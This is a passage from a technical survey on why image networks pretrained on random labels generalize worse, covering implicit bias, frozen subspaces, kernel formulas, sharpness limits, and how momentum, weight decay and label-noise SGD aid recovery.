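| Momentum in the second stage | None with plain SGD | 0.9 |
| Main outcome | Final test accuracy | Speed of training |

The change of images cannot be the whole explanation, since the VGG16 networks lost test accuracy even on images they had never seen with random labels. The amount of memorization probably matters, because three experiments found more damage when it increased, whether through more copies, more swapped labels or more epochs. Momentum may also matter. It removed nearly all of the damage by itself in the ResNet-18 experiments of Liu and colleagues, but evidently not in the VGG16 experiments of Maennel and colleagues. None of these studies varies the images, the amount of memorization and the treatment of the weights one at a time while measuring final test accuracy, so the contribution of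 each is still unknown.

Maennel and colleagues attribute the faster training to what the first layer learns. Small patches of natural images vary more in some directions than others, and the eigenvectors of the patches' covariance matrix give these directions. They prove that, for Gaussian inputs, the covariance matrix of the first-layer weights after training on random labels has the same eigenvectors as that of the inputs. The proof is a symmetry argument. Random labels contain no information about the inputs, so a rotation that leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged must also leave the distribution of trained weights unchanged. The weights can therefore vary more in some directions than others only where the inputs do.

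To test whether this alignment causes the speed-up, they replaced the trained filters of a simple convolutional network with random ones drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. The new filters contained no memorized labels, but the network trained as fast as the pretrained one, within measurement error. In the cases where pretraining instead slowed training down, they found that many ReLU units in the later layers stopped activating as soon as the labels changed, which left the network with fewer working units. Wider layers reduced the problem.

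More recent work suggests that alignment explains only part of the effect of pretraining on random labels. Yu and Guth (2026), in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, trained a seven-layer convolutional network on one set of random labels for CIFAR-10 and then on another. After a warm-up of about five epochs, each further epoch of pretraining shortened training on the second set by roughly one epoch. This held when both stages used the same images, and roughly held when they used separate halves of the dataset. Pretraining on images made of random pixels also helped, even though such images contain no natural patterns for the weights to align with. For some lengths of pretraining, it shortened later training by more epochs than the pretraining itself took.

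Yu and Guth traced part of the gain to the size of the weights alone. Over 45 epochs on random labels, the last layer's weights grew by a factor of about 24, while the convolutional layers' weights grew by only 14%. A network that kept only the pretrained last layer learned faster, but the advantage vanished when they scaled that layer back to its original norm. The advantage from the convolutional layers remained after the same rescaling. This matters for the comparison in the table, because Maennel and colleagues discard the enlarged last layer and Liu and colleagues keep it. Yu and Guth deliberately didn't study generalization, so their results don't show whether the enlarged layer contributes to the loss of test accuracy.

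A few experiments also found better test performance. Maennel and colleagues ran 960 CIFAR-10 trainings with randomly chosen settings, and in several groups a VGG16 that kept only its pretrained first layer did better on the test set than one trained from scratch. A second batch of 960 runs, with slightly different ranges of settings, did not show this improvement. On ImageNet, a VGG16 pretrained on 500,000 images with random labels sometimes gained slightly in test accuracy on true labels. The gains are small and irregular, but they fit the idea that early layers learn something general from random labels while later layers learn something harmful.

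A clearer benefit appears in artificial tasks. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, studied a parity problem in which each input is a string of 20 values, all $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is the product of six of them. A two-layer network learned the task faster if it first trained on a small set of inputs with random labels. In such a network, the gradient of the first layer is proportional to the weights of the second, which start very small. In any small sample of $N$ inputs, the inputs and labels have chance correlations of around $1/\sqrt{N}$. These make the second layer grow, and the first layer then learns faster. Their theory predicts this for random labels as well as true ones. But the large dataset for the parity task contains all 1,048,576 possible inputs. A network that fits all of them has no unseen inputs to get wrong, so the experiment could not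 have produced a bad global minimum.

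## Why does plain gradient descent keep the effects of a bad start?

Gradient descent only changes a network in ways that affect its outputs on the training examples. If the network has far more weights than those examples constrain, much of the effect of earlier training can remain even after the network fits new labels perfectly. Theorists have proved this for linear models and very wide networks. The proofs don't apply to networks such as ResNet-18, though the explanation is plausible for them.

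### A model with two weights

Suppose the correct output is the sum of two input numbers. A linear model computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, so the correct weights are $w = (1,1)$. The training set has a single example, the input $(1,1)$ with label 2. Training minimizes half the squared error, $\tfrac12(w\cdot x - y)^2$, whose gradient is $(w\cdot x - y)\,x$. Every step therefore moves the weights along the input $x$.

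To create a bad start, we pretrain the model from zero weights on two wrong labels, 0 for the input $(1,1)$ and 10 for an extra input $(1,-1)$, whose correct output is 0. Fitting both requires $w_1 + w_2 = 0$ and $w_1 - w_2 = 10$, which gives the weights $(5,-5)$. We then retrain on the true example alone. Each step adds the same amount to both weights, and training ends when their sum is 2, at $(6,-4)$. The model now fits its training set exactly but still outputs 10 instead of 0 on $(1,-1)$. Without the pretraining, it would have ended at $(1,1)$, which is correct on every input.

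This result requires the extra input. If pretraining uses only the input $(1,1)$, with any wrong label $a$, it takes the weights from zero to $(a/2, a/2)$, and retraining then brings them to $(1,1)$, whatever $a$ was. Wrong labels also have no lasting effect on a linear model with many examples if pretraining and retraining use the same inputs, because pretraining then changes only the part of the weights that the true labels later determine.

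So pretraining can do lasting harm to a linear model only if it uses extra or altered inputs. For example, suppose we set the second number of the training input to zero and give the altered copy $(1,0)$ the label 10. Pretraining on this copy alone moves the weights from zero to $(10,0)$. Retraining then lowers both weights by 4 and ends at $(6,-4)$, the same bad solution as before.

### What weight decay does to the leftover

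Weight decay shrinks the part of the weights that the training example cannot change. Suppose we add the penalty $\tfrac12\cdot 0.01\,\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the loss and use a learning rate of 0.1. The example contributes no gradient along the direction $(1,-1)$, so each step multiplies the leftover $(5,-5)$ by $1 - 0.1\cdot 0.01 = 0.999$. This leftover part halves about every 700 steps, and less than 1% remains after 5,000 steps. The penalty also shrinks the useful part of the weights, which settles near $(0.995, 0.995)$, so the model predicts 1.99 instead of 2.

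Weight decay removes the leftover much more slowly than training fits the data. The error on the training example falls by about a fifth at each step and is close to its final value after 30 steps, when 97% of the leftover remains. Weight decay would therefore hardly help a run that stopped as soon as it fitted the data. Liu and colleagues used a penalty of 0.0005 in their CIFAR-10 experiments. With their learning rates but without momentum, a full run would shrink a component that no training gradient affected to about 4% of its original size.

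### The closest solution to the start

All the perfect fits in the two-weight example lie on the line $w_1 + w_2 = 2$. Starting from $(5,-5)$, gradient descent converges to the closest point on this line, $(6,-4)$, which is 1.4 away. The correct solution, $(1,1)$, is 7.2 away. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, explain why this happens in any linear regression with more weights than examples. The weight vector is the sum of two parts, the first a weighted sum of the training inputs and the second perpendicular to all of them. The first part must be the same in every perfect fit because the labels determine it. Gradient descent never changes the second part, so it converges to the perfect fit closest to its start.

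*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) shows that the learning rate and batch size don't affect this endpoint for the squared loss and similar losses. Soudry and colleagues note that momentum doesn't affect it for least squares either, because momentum only adds up steps that lie along the training inputs. The endpoint is the smallest-norm solution described earlier if training starts at zero, but the same implicit bias preserves the damage from bad pretraining if training starts there.

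Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call the directions that training never changes a frozen subspace, and they calculate its cost. In their setting, a linear model with $N$ inputs learns from $P$ random examples, which a "teacher" model with random weights has labeled. If $P < N$, a fraction $1 - P/N$ of the directions is frozen. With noise-free labels, their formula for the expected squared error after unlimited training reduces to

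$$\Bigl(1 - \frac{P}{N}\Bigr)\bigl(\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_0^2\bigr),$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of the teacher's weights and $\sigma_0^2$ that of the learner's starting weights. Starting weights three times as large as the teacher's make the error ten times what it would be from a start at zero. With more examples than inputs, there are no frozen directions and the influence of the start eventually disappears. Advani and Saxe also find a frozen subspace in deep linear networks with a single output.

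A ResNet-18 has frozen directions on CIFAR-10 because it has about 11 million weights but only 500,000 quantities to fit, ten outputs for each of 50,000 training images. Near any setting of the weights, at least 95% of the directions therefore leave all the training outputs unchanged, to a first approximation. Many of these directions may still change the outputs on new images. A linear classifier on the raw pixels would probably have no frozen directions, because each image has only 3,072 numbers and there are 50,000 images.

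### A formula for very wide networks

The output of a neural network is not linear in its weights, but for a small enough change it is nearly so. In one theory of very wide networks, training moves the weights so little that this approximation remains accurate throughout. The network then behaves like a linear model whose input features are the gradients $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ of its output at the starting weights $\theta_0$. If the starting function is $f_0$, training to zero squared loss gives the final function

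$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\bigl(y - f_0(X)\bigr).$$

Here $x$ is any input, $X$ is the list of $n$ training inputs, $y$ is the list of their labels, and $f_0(X)$ gives the network's outputs on $X$ before training. The kernel $K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$ measures how strongly a gradient step on one input changes the output on another. $K(x,X)$ is the row of $n$ kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs, and $K(X,X)$ is the $n\times n$ matrix of kernel values between pairs of training inputs. The formula applies when this matrix is invertible.

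The formula follows from the same argument as in the linear case. Gradient descent can only change the weights by a linear combination of the training examples' gradients. Multiplying the starting errors $y - f_0(X)$ by $K(X,X)^{-1}$ gives the coefficients that correct every error, and multiplying these coefficients by $K(x,X)$ gives the change in the output on $x$.

Regrouping the terms separates the effect of the labels from that of the start:

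$$f_\infty(x) = K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}y + \bigl[f_0(x) - K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}f_0(X)\bigr].$$

The term with $y$ is what training would produce if the starting function were zero everywhere. The bracket is the part of the starting function that remains after training. It is the difference between that function and the network's best reconstruction of it from its values on the training inputs. In the two-weight model, the kernel is the dot product $x\cdot x'$, which is zero for $(1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$, so training on $(1,1)$ cannot correct the starting output of 10 on $(1,-1)$.

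The formula also shows which kinds of pretraining do damage. Suppose pretraining began from a function $f_r$ and fitted random labels $\tilde y$ on the same inputs $X$. By the first formula, the resulting start is $f_0(x) = f_r(x) + K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}(\tilde y - f_r(X))$, and its outputs on $X$ are $\tilde y$. Putting this into the bracket makes the random labels cancel, which leaves

$$f_r(x) - K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}f_r(X).$$

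This is the leftover the network would have had without pretraining. If pretraining also used other inputs, their effect on $f_0$ cancels only to the extent that the network can reconstruct it from the training inputs. If the kernel stays the same, random labels do lasting harm only through extra or altered inputs, as in the linear model.

Even an ordinary random start can increase the trained network's error. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, prove that a random starting function with mean zero adds a separate term to the expected squared error. This term is the average error the network would make if it were trained to reproduce the starting function from that function's values on the training inputs. It is never negative, and it shrinks as the training set grows.

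They tested the formula on a network with two hidden layers of 5,000 units each and large starting weights. After training on ten points of a sine curve, the network's output passed through all ten but fluctuated between them, and the formula predicted this output accurately. To remove what was left of the starting output, they trained the scaled difference between two copies of a network with identical starting weights, which makes the starting output zero without changing the kernel. This gave a much lower test error on a dataset of Boston house prices, with 400 training examples.

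The same change also improved generalization in a more ordinary MNIST network, with cross-entropy loss and four hidden layers of 400 units, where the theory doesn't strictly apply. These experiments support the idea that a network's starting function affects its final one. But they used random starts, so they don't show that memorized labels hurt generalization in the same way.

### Why SGD can stay at a perfect fit

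SGD chooses its batches at random, and one might expect this noise to carry a network out of a bad minimum even after it fits the data. Under squared loss, the gradient for one example is

$$\bigl(f(x) - y\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta f(x).$$

At an exact fit, $f(x) - y$ is zero for every example, so the gradient is zero for every batch. Batch sampling then adds no noise, and SGD stops moving. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) make this point specifically about bad global minima in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*.

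The noise in SGD would persist if the network could not fit its training labels exactly. Suppose the same input appears twice in the training set, with labels 0 and 2. The best output is 1, where the two gradients cancel. SGD with one example per batch uses only one of these gradients at a time, so it keeps moving the output back and forth. In a network that can fit all its labels, the noise fades as training proceeds. The variance of the noise is proportional to the loss in the analysis in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Wu and Su, 2023).

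But a real run only approaches an exact fit, and some minima repel runs that come close. Whether a minimum does this depends on its sharpness, or how fast the loss rises when the weights change. One measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ can settle only at minima where this eigenvalue is at most $2/\eta$. Near a sharper minimum, each step overshoots by more than the one before.

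A model whose output is the product $ab$ of two weights illustrates this. With a target of 1 and the loss $\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at a perfect fit is $a^2 + b^2$. The stability limit for a learning rate of 0.5 is 4, but the eigenvalue at the perfect fit $(2.5, 0.4)$ is 6.41. A run that starts nearby at $(2.5, 0.41)$ oscillates more and more widely, leaves the region and settles near $(-1,-1)$, where the eigenvalue is 2.

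The condition is stricter for SGD. Wu and Su prove that, with one example per batch, a minimum can be stable only if the sum of all the eigenvalues is at most $2/\eta$. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) describes an experiment on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, in which full-batch gradient descent had almost converged. After a switch to SGD, the network left that minimum and reached another with a slightly lower test error. This instability can push a network out of sharp minima, but not out of a bad minimum that is flat enough for the learning rate. It doesn't reliably keep SGD away from bad minima, since Liu and colleagues' plain SGD runs ended at them with a standard schedule.

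### How slowly cross-entropy removes the leftover

With cross-entropy loss, gradient descent never reaches an exact fit where it would stop, and in a linear classifier the effect of the start eventually fades. Soudry and colleagues' theorem implies that the weights turn toward the widest-margin separator wherever they begin, because the part of the weights along that separator keeps growing while the part left over from the start stays the same size.

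This can take far longer than any real training run. For example, suppose the two-weight model again starts at $(5,-5)$ and trains on the input $(1,1)$, labeled positive, with the logistic loss and a learning rate of 0.1. The weights follow the path $(5+c,\,-5+c)$, where $c$ grows roughly as half the logarithm of the number of steps. The true rule is the sign of $x_1 + x_2$, so the input $(0,1)$ is also positive, but the model gets it wrong until $c$ reaches 5, which takes about 110,000 steps. For the input $(-0.5, 1)$, $c$ must reach 15, which takes about $5\times10^{13}$ steps. Cross-entropy therefore changes what happens in the limit, but a bad start can still determine a network's predictions after any realistic number of steps.

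### Networks whose features change

Some of these results extend beyond linear models. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove that gradient descent on a nonlinear model reaches a perfect fit at most $4\beta/\alpha$ times as far from the start as the closest perfect fit. Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are lower and upper bounds on the singular values of the Jacobian, the matrix of the training examples' gradients, in a region around the start. The theorem requires the Jacobian to change little within that region. The bound can also be loose. If $\beta/\alpha$ is 100, it allows training to end 400 times as far from the start as the closest perfect fit.

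*Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact result for a network that learns new features. Each hidden unit squares a weighted sum of the inputs, and the output is the average of these squares. The network learns from a teacher of the same type with at most as many hidden units. Rotating the hidden units' weight vectors into one another leaves the output unchanged, so the zero-error solutions form a continuous family.

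Bocchi and colleagues prove that SGD reaches the member of this family closest to its start. The proof tracks the overlaps between the network's weight vectors and the teacher's. A matrix computed from these overlaps stays constant throughout training and determines which rotation the run reaches. The proof covers small learning rates and very high-dimensional inputs, with a fresh example at every step. They leave training on a finite dataset to future work. The proof shows that the start can determine the final weights even when features change, but not that a bad start leads to bad generalization, because all the solutions in the family compute the same function.

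No such theorem covers the image networks of Liu and colleagues. As *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, the solution reached in a nonconvex problem may depend strongly on the learning rate and the noise as well as on the start. Two experiments conflict with the linear picture. Momentum doesn't change the endpoint in linear regression, yet momentum alone removed nearly all the damage in ResNet-18. Liao and colleagues found lasting harm after pretraining on unaltered images, which the wide-network formula rules out if the kernel stays fixed. A likely explanation is that memorization changed the network's features, and with them the kernel. Retraining would then generalize worse even without any leftover, because the new kernel compares images using features the network learned while fitting random labels.

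The linear model still suggests why altered copies might make the damage worse. A copy with some pixels set to zero corresponds to the input $(1,0)$ in the two-weight example. Training on it can move the weights in directions that training on the original images doesn't correct. More copies would move the weights in more such directions, which is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that test accuracy was lower when they used more copies. This explanation is an inference from the linear model, not one of their findings. More copies also mean more random labels to memorize, which could change the features further.

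To separate these explanations, one could give each image a single random label, then pretrain one very wide network on altered images and another on unaltered ones. If the kernel stays fixed, only pretraining on the altered images should do lasting harm. Similar harm in both networks would suggest that pretraining changed the features.

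## What lets training recover from a bad start?

Several changes to plain SGD can undo the damage from a random-label start, and some of them are not regularizers. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, data augmentation combined with weight decay removed nearly all of the damage, and so did momentum alone. They attribute most of the recovery to explicit regularization. However, momentum and weight decay also increase the effective step size, which could explain much of the recovery.

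### Eight combinations of three additions

Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with every combination of data augmentation, weight decay and momentum. Training accuracy was above 99.99% in every case. The table gives mean test accuracy in percent and the gap between the two starts in percentage points. The gap was calculated before rounding.

| Added to plain SGD | Random start | Random-label start | Gap |
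|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8 | 56.0 | 28.8 |
| Augmentation | 93.4 | 89.4 | 4.0 |
| Weight decay | 87.4 | 83.2 | 4.2 |
| Momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 | 0.2 |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.7 | 94.2 | 0.5 |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4 | 92.8 | 0.7 |
| Weight decay and momentum | 89.1 | 88.9 | 0.1 |
| All three | 95.3 | 95.3 | 0.0 |

They summarize the results by saying that each addition alone repairs most of the damage, and that with any two the start no longer matters. The momentum results don't fit this well. Momentum alone left a gap of 0.2 points, about the size of the variation between seeds, and adding augmentation made the gap larger. With weight decay alone, accuracy from the random-label start varied by 3.7 points between seeds, while no other entry varied by more than 0.9. Weight decay may have repaired the damage almost completely in some runs and much less in others.

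In this experiment, augmentation and weight decay together nearly closed the gap without momentum, and momentum did the same without either of them. Explicit regularization was therefore sufficient for recovery but not necessary. Liu and colleagues credit only explicit regularization in their abstract, but they add momentum in their conclusion. One conference reviewer objected to the claim that explicit regularization "is stronger" than implicit bias, and the meta-review recommended "can be stronger" instead, a weaker claim that the table supports.

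### Momentum and the length of a step

Momentum doesn't penalize any network or favor one kind of solution in the loss. It keeps a running sum $v$ of past gradients and moves the weights along that sum:

$$v_{t+1} = \beta v_t + g_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, v_{t+1}.$$

If the gradient $g$ stays the same for a while, momentum's weighted sum of gradients approaches $g/(1-\beta)$. With the coefficient $\beta = 0.9$ that Liu and colleagues used, this limit is ten times the gradient, and the sum reaches 90% of that limit in 22 steps. A learning rate of 0.1 then moves the weights about as far per step as a rate of 1.0 would without momentum.

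*Predicting Training Time Without Training* (2020) derives this approximation and notes that it may fail when both the momentum and the learning rate are large, because the gradient then changes before the sum has settled. *When and Why Momentum Accelerates SGD* (2023) tests it by comparing runs with the same effective rate $\eta/(1-\beta)$. At small effective rates, the amount of momentum made almost no difference. Above a certain rate, runs with more momentum did better, and raising the learning rate of plain SGD could not close the gap.

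Liu and colleagues used the same learning rate for runs with and without momentum, so the effective rate was ten times as high in the runs with momentum. They used standard schedules so that the learning rate itself wouldn't cause an escape from a bad minimum, but momentum lengthens the steps even when the nominal rate stays the same.

Two conference reviewers of the paper by Liu and colleagues asked for better controls. One worried that the high learning rate at the start of training on true labels might easily push the network out of a minimum it had reached at a low rate, and asked for runs at a constant rate. The other suggested that a large learning rate alone might make the network forget the random labels, and that a lower rate would then let it converge. The most direct control would be plain SGD from the random-label start with a learning rate of 1.0. If it also reached about 89%,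 the step size would explain the momentum result. If it stayed near 56% or failed to train, momentum would have to be doing something other than changing the step size.

The results from ordinary random starts are another reason to suspect the step size. Momentum raised test accuracy in those runs by 4.4 points, more than weight decay did. Liu and colleagues had tuned the schedule for fast convergence, and its steps may have been too small for good generalization without momentum.

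### Weight decay under batch normalization

Weight decay looks like a clearer case of regularization, and in a linear model it directly shrinks the leftover from a bad start. In a ResNet-18, however, batch normalization cancels any change in the scale of most layers' weights, so a penalty on their size doesn't favor one function over another. It does affect how quickly training changes the function. If the weights become $c$ times larger, the gradient becomes $c$ times smaller, so one step changes their direction by an amount proportional to

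$$\frac{\eta}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}.$$

The gradient is also perpendicular to these weights, so each plain gradient step increases their norm. Without weight decay, the norm keeps growing and each step turns the weights less. Weight decay limits the norm, so later steps can still change the weights' direction.

Li and Arora (2019), in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning*, prove an exact equivalence for networks whose predictions don't depend on the scale of the weights. Training with a learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, but no momentum, produces the same sequence of functions as training without weight decay at the growing rate

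$$\tilde\eta_t = \eta\,(1-\lambda\eta)^{-2t-1}.$$

With the settings of Liu and colleagues, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, the equivalent rate grows by about 4% per epoch, or by a factor of about 350 over the 150 epochs before the first cut in the learning rate. The weights in the equivalent run grow too, so its steps don't become 350 times as large relative to the weights. The theorem also covers momentum, which makes the growth faster. Li and Arora trained a 32-layer residual network with momentum of 0.9, replacing weight decay in the first phase with a learning rate that rose by 48% per epoch.

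*Norm matters* (2018) had already found this pattern when it trained a VGG11 on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, but corrected the learning rate to give the same effective steps as a run with weight decay. The two runs had similar accuracy throughout training. This was ordinary training, so it doesn't show that the same correction would let training recover from a random-label start. The meta-reviewer pointed Liu and colleagues to Li and Arora's result and asked them to clarify the issue or test it.

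The equivalence may also explain why plain SGD recovers so poorly. Memorizing the random labels at least doubled the norm of the ResNet-18's weights, according to the published distances. If the normalized layers grew in the same proportion, a gradient step at a given learning rate rotated their weights at most a quarter as far as it would from a random start. The full recipe later shrank the norm by a factor of 11.4 to 13.4, so each step at the same learning rate would rotate the weights 130 to 180 times as far. These figures are inferred from norms of the whole network, and Liu and colleagues didn't measure the effective steps.

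Data augmentation is a better test of regularization because it changes the training examples and leaves the step rule alone. By itself it raised accuracy from the random-label start by 33 points. One likely reason is that altered copies constrain the network in more directions. If crops shift each image by up to four pixels either way, a common choice, every image has 81 positions and, with flips, 162 versions. The network then has to fit 81 million output values instead of 500,000, with only about 11 million weights. The versions are so similar that they constrain the weights much less than this count suggests, and a gap of 4 points remained. Still, explicit regularization evidently has an effect that a change in step size doesn't explain.

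### Minima that are too sharp for the step

Larger steps can also rule out some minima, because gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ can't settle where the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$. At a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. Near a minimum, each step multiplies the displacement along a direction of curvature $h$ by about $1-\eta h$. With a curvature of 25, this factor is $-1.5$, and after ten steps the weights are about 58 times as far from the minimum along that direction.

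*Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent* (2026) proves the limit for the broad class of losses definable by polynomial equations and inequalities. For almost every step size $\eta$ and starting point, if gradient descent converges, the curvature at the end point is at most $2/\eta$ in every direction. The result doesn't guarantee that a run will converge.

Kamber and Parhi (2025), in *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization*, showed gradient descent escaping a minimum in a problem where they could calculate the sharpness exactly. The problem was to factor a 10 by 20 matrix into three matrices. They started gradient descent within $10^{-12}$ of a minimum, displaced along the direction of greatest curvature. When the step size was at most 2 divided by that curvature, the run converged. When the step size was larger, the run left the minimum, the training error spiked,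 and the run eventually settled at another minimum unless the step size was very large. A step size slightly above the limit is enough for escape because the distance from the minimum grows exponentially. If each step multiplies it by 1.1, a displacement of $10^{-12}$ grows to 1 in about 290 steps.

Every minimum in this problem multiplies out to the same matrix, so they all generalize equally well and differ only in how they divide that matrix among the factors. The demonstration therefore doesn't show recovery from bad generalization. Kamber and Parhi also warn that their analysis doesn't carry over to cross-entropy, where the curvature can vanish as the fit improves. With two classes, the curvature of the loss with respect to the difference between their scores is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. This is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.00005 when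 the correct class's score leads by 10. Confident predictions can therefore make a bad minimum flat enough to be stable.

The rule can still matter when the learning rate changes. At a rate of 0.001, the last in Liu and colleagues' schedule, minima with a curvature of up to 2,000 are stable, but at 0.1 the limit is 20. If the first stage ended at a low rate, restarting at 0.1 could push the network away from where it had settled, as the first reviewer feared. Plain SGD still ended at 56.0% after restarting at 0.1, so restarting at that rate was not enough for the network to recover.

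Momentum changes the limit in a way that depends on the batch size. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, tracked "batch sharpness", the average curvature of a batch's loss along that batch's own gradient. Under plain SGD it tends to rise until it reaches about $2/\eta$. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) likewise finds batch sharpness near this value, even though the largest curvature of the full training loss stays below the level it reaches under full-batch training. With momentum, Andreyev and colleagues found two different plateaus:

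$$\frac{2(1-\beta)}{\eta}\ \text{ for small batches}, \qquad \frac{2(1+\beta)}{\eta}\ \text{ for large batches}.$$

With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$ and momentum of $\beta = 0.9$, the curvature limit is 2 for small batches and 38 for large ones, compared with 20 for plain SGD. Momentum therefore pushes training toward much flatter regions when batches are small and allows sharper ones when they are large. To check that the plateaus in curvature reflected instability, runs were restarted from saved weights with slightly less stable settings. The loss spiked, and the curvature then settled near the new limit.

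It is unclear whether Liu and colleagues' batches of 128 count as small or large. Andreyev and colleagues used squared loss, and on their subset of 8,000 CIFAR-10 images "small" meant 16 or fewer. They place much practical CIFAR-10 training between the two regimes. With batches of 128, momentum could tighten or loosen the limit on sharpness, so instability alone can't explain the recovery. Andreyev and colleagues also found that plain SGD with a learning rate of $\eta/(1-\beta)$ reached about the same sharpness as small-batch momentum but followed a different path. The control at a rate of 1.0 might therefore match the momentum run's sharpness without matching its test accuracy.

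Recovering from a random-label start also differs from escaping a bad minimum, because a network that has just memorized random labels begins training on the true labels far from any minimum of the true-label loss. The limit $2/\eta$ on sharpness affects where training can settle, but much of the recovery may depend on how far the early steps move the weights before the network fits the true labels.

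### Random errors in the labels

Damian and colleagues studied a method that can leave a bad minimum after training has reached it. Ordinary SGD stops at an exact fit under squared loss, and label-noise SGD prevents this by changing the labels slightly at every step:

1. Draw a random batch of $B$ examples.
2. Add a fresh random error, $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$, to each label in the batch.
3. Take a gradient step on the altered labels.

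The errors average to zero and have nothing to do with the inputs, yet they push the weights consistently in one direction. The earlier model with output $ab$ and a target of 1 shows why. Its flattest perfect fits have $a^2 = b^2$. If the altered label minus the output is $r$, a gradient step replaces $a$ with $a + \eta r b$ and $b$ with $b + \eta r a$. Multiplying out gives

$$a_{\text{new}}^2 - b_{\text{new}}^2 = (1-\eta^2r^2)\,(a^2-b^2).$$

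Without label noise, $r$ goes to zero as the model fits its target, and any remaining imbalance between the weights is permanent. At $(2.5, 0.4)$, for example, the curvature is 6.41, well below the stability limit of 20 for a step size of 0.1, so gradient descent stays there. With label errors of 0.5, $r^2$ is on average at least 0.25. The imbalance then shrinks by at least 0.25% per step on average and halves within about 280 steps. As it shrinks, the model drifts toward a flatter minimum, which the step size alone would not have made it do.

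For a general network, Damian and colleagues show that the method behaves approximately like gradient descent on the training loss plus a penalty $\lambda R(\theta)$, where

$$\lambda = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B}, \qquad R(\theta) = -\frac{1}{2\eta}\sum_i \log\Bigl(1-\frac{\eta h_i}{2}\Bigr),$$

and the $h_i$ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian. For small steps, $R$ is a quarter of their sum. Large eigenvalues cost disproportionately more as they approach $2/\eta$. At a learning rate of 0.1, an eigenvalue of 2 contributes 0.53 and one of 19 contributes 15.0, where a quarter of each would be 0.5 and 4.75. Larger steps and smaller batches strengthen the penalty, and momentum divides $\lambda$ by $1-\beta$, which means a tenfold increase at $\beta = 0.9$.

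The theorem assumes a smooth network, which strictly speaking excludes ReLU units, and a learning rate a fixed margin below the stability limit. It also assumes that the training loss is not too flat near its minima and that the run starts close to a point with nearly zero loss. Under these assumptions, with high probability, the run comes near an approximately stationary point of the penalized loss, where the slope is close to zero, within a polynomial number of steps. That point need not be the flattest minimum, and the theorem does not guarantee anything about test accuracy.

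To test the method, Damian and colleagues started from two networks with perfect training accuracy. They trained one from random weights with full-batch gradient descent, reaching 76% test accuracy. They first trained the other on random labels, with ten altered copies of each image, and then on the true labels for 1,000 epochs, reaching 48%. Both were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with group normalization, which doesn't mix examples within a batch. For label noise, they flipped labels at random with probability 0.2, and they used no data augmentation or weight decay.

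Label-noise SGD starting from the 76% network reached the accuracy of ordinary SGD from a random start, and starting from the 48% network it came within one percentage point of it. The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues fell as test accuracy rose, but this correlation doesn't establish that flatness caused the improvement. Higher learning rates gave stronger regularization, as the theory predicts. Adding momentum also improved the results, and Damian and colleagues attribute the improvement to the tenfold increase in the penalty.

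This is direct evidence that training can leave a bad minimum without weight decay, augmentation or momentum, but weaker evidence that the label noise was essential. They made the 48% network at a learning rate of 0.01, then varied the maximum rate in the label-noise runs. They argue that ordinary SGD would stay at both starting points, but their reported baseline starts from random weights. Running ordinary SGD from the same two networks, at the same higher rates, would show how much of the escape came from the larger steps.

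Other kinds of noise can have a similar effect if they don't vanish at a minimum. Wang and Rhee (2025), in *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape*, compare ordinary noise with heavy-tailed noise, in which very large values are rare but not negligible. With ordinary noise, the time needed to leave a minimum grows exponentially as the step size shrinks. With heavy-tailed noise and a cap on the length of each step, it grows roughly as

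$$\eta^{-[J(\alpha-1)+1]},$$

where $J$ is the number of capped jumps needed to get out and $\alpha$ describes how rare large values are. For $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\eta = 0.001$, this gives about 32,000 steps for a minimum that one jump can leave and a million for one that needs two, up to constant factors. Training thus spends nearly all its time in the widest regions. In their image experiments, adding such noise and capping it produced flatter minima and better test accuracy than standard SGD. They did not design those experiments to start from memorized labels, so the method is a plausible remedy for a bad start but not a demonstrated one.

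### When during training the additions matter

Weight decay acts mostly while the learning rate is high, because each step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay coefficient. In the CIFAR-10 schedule of Liu and colleagues, 93% of the total shrinkage happens in the first 150 of 350 epochs. A component of the weights that the training gradients never change would shrink to about 5% of its original size by then, and to about 4% by the end of the run.

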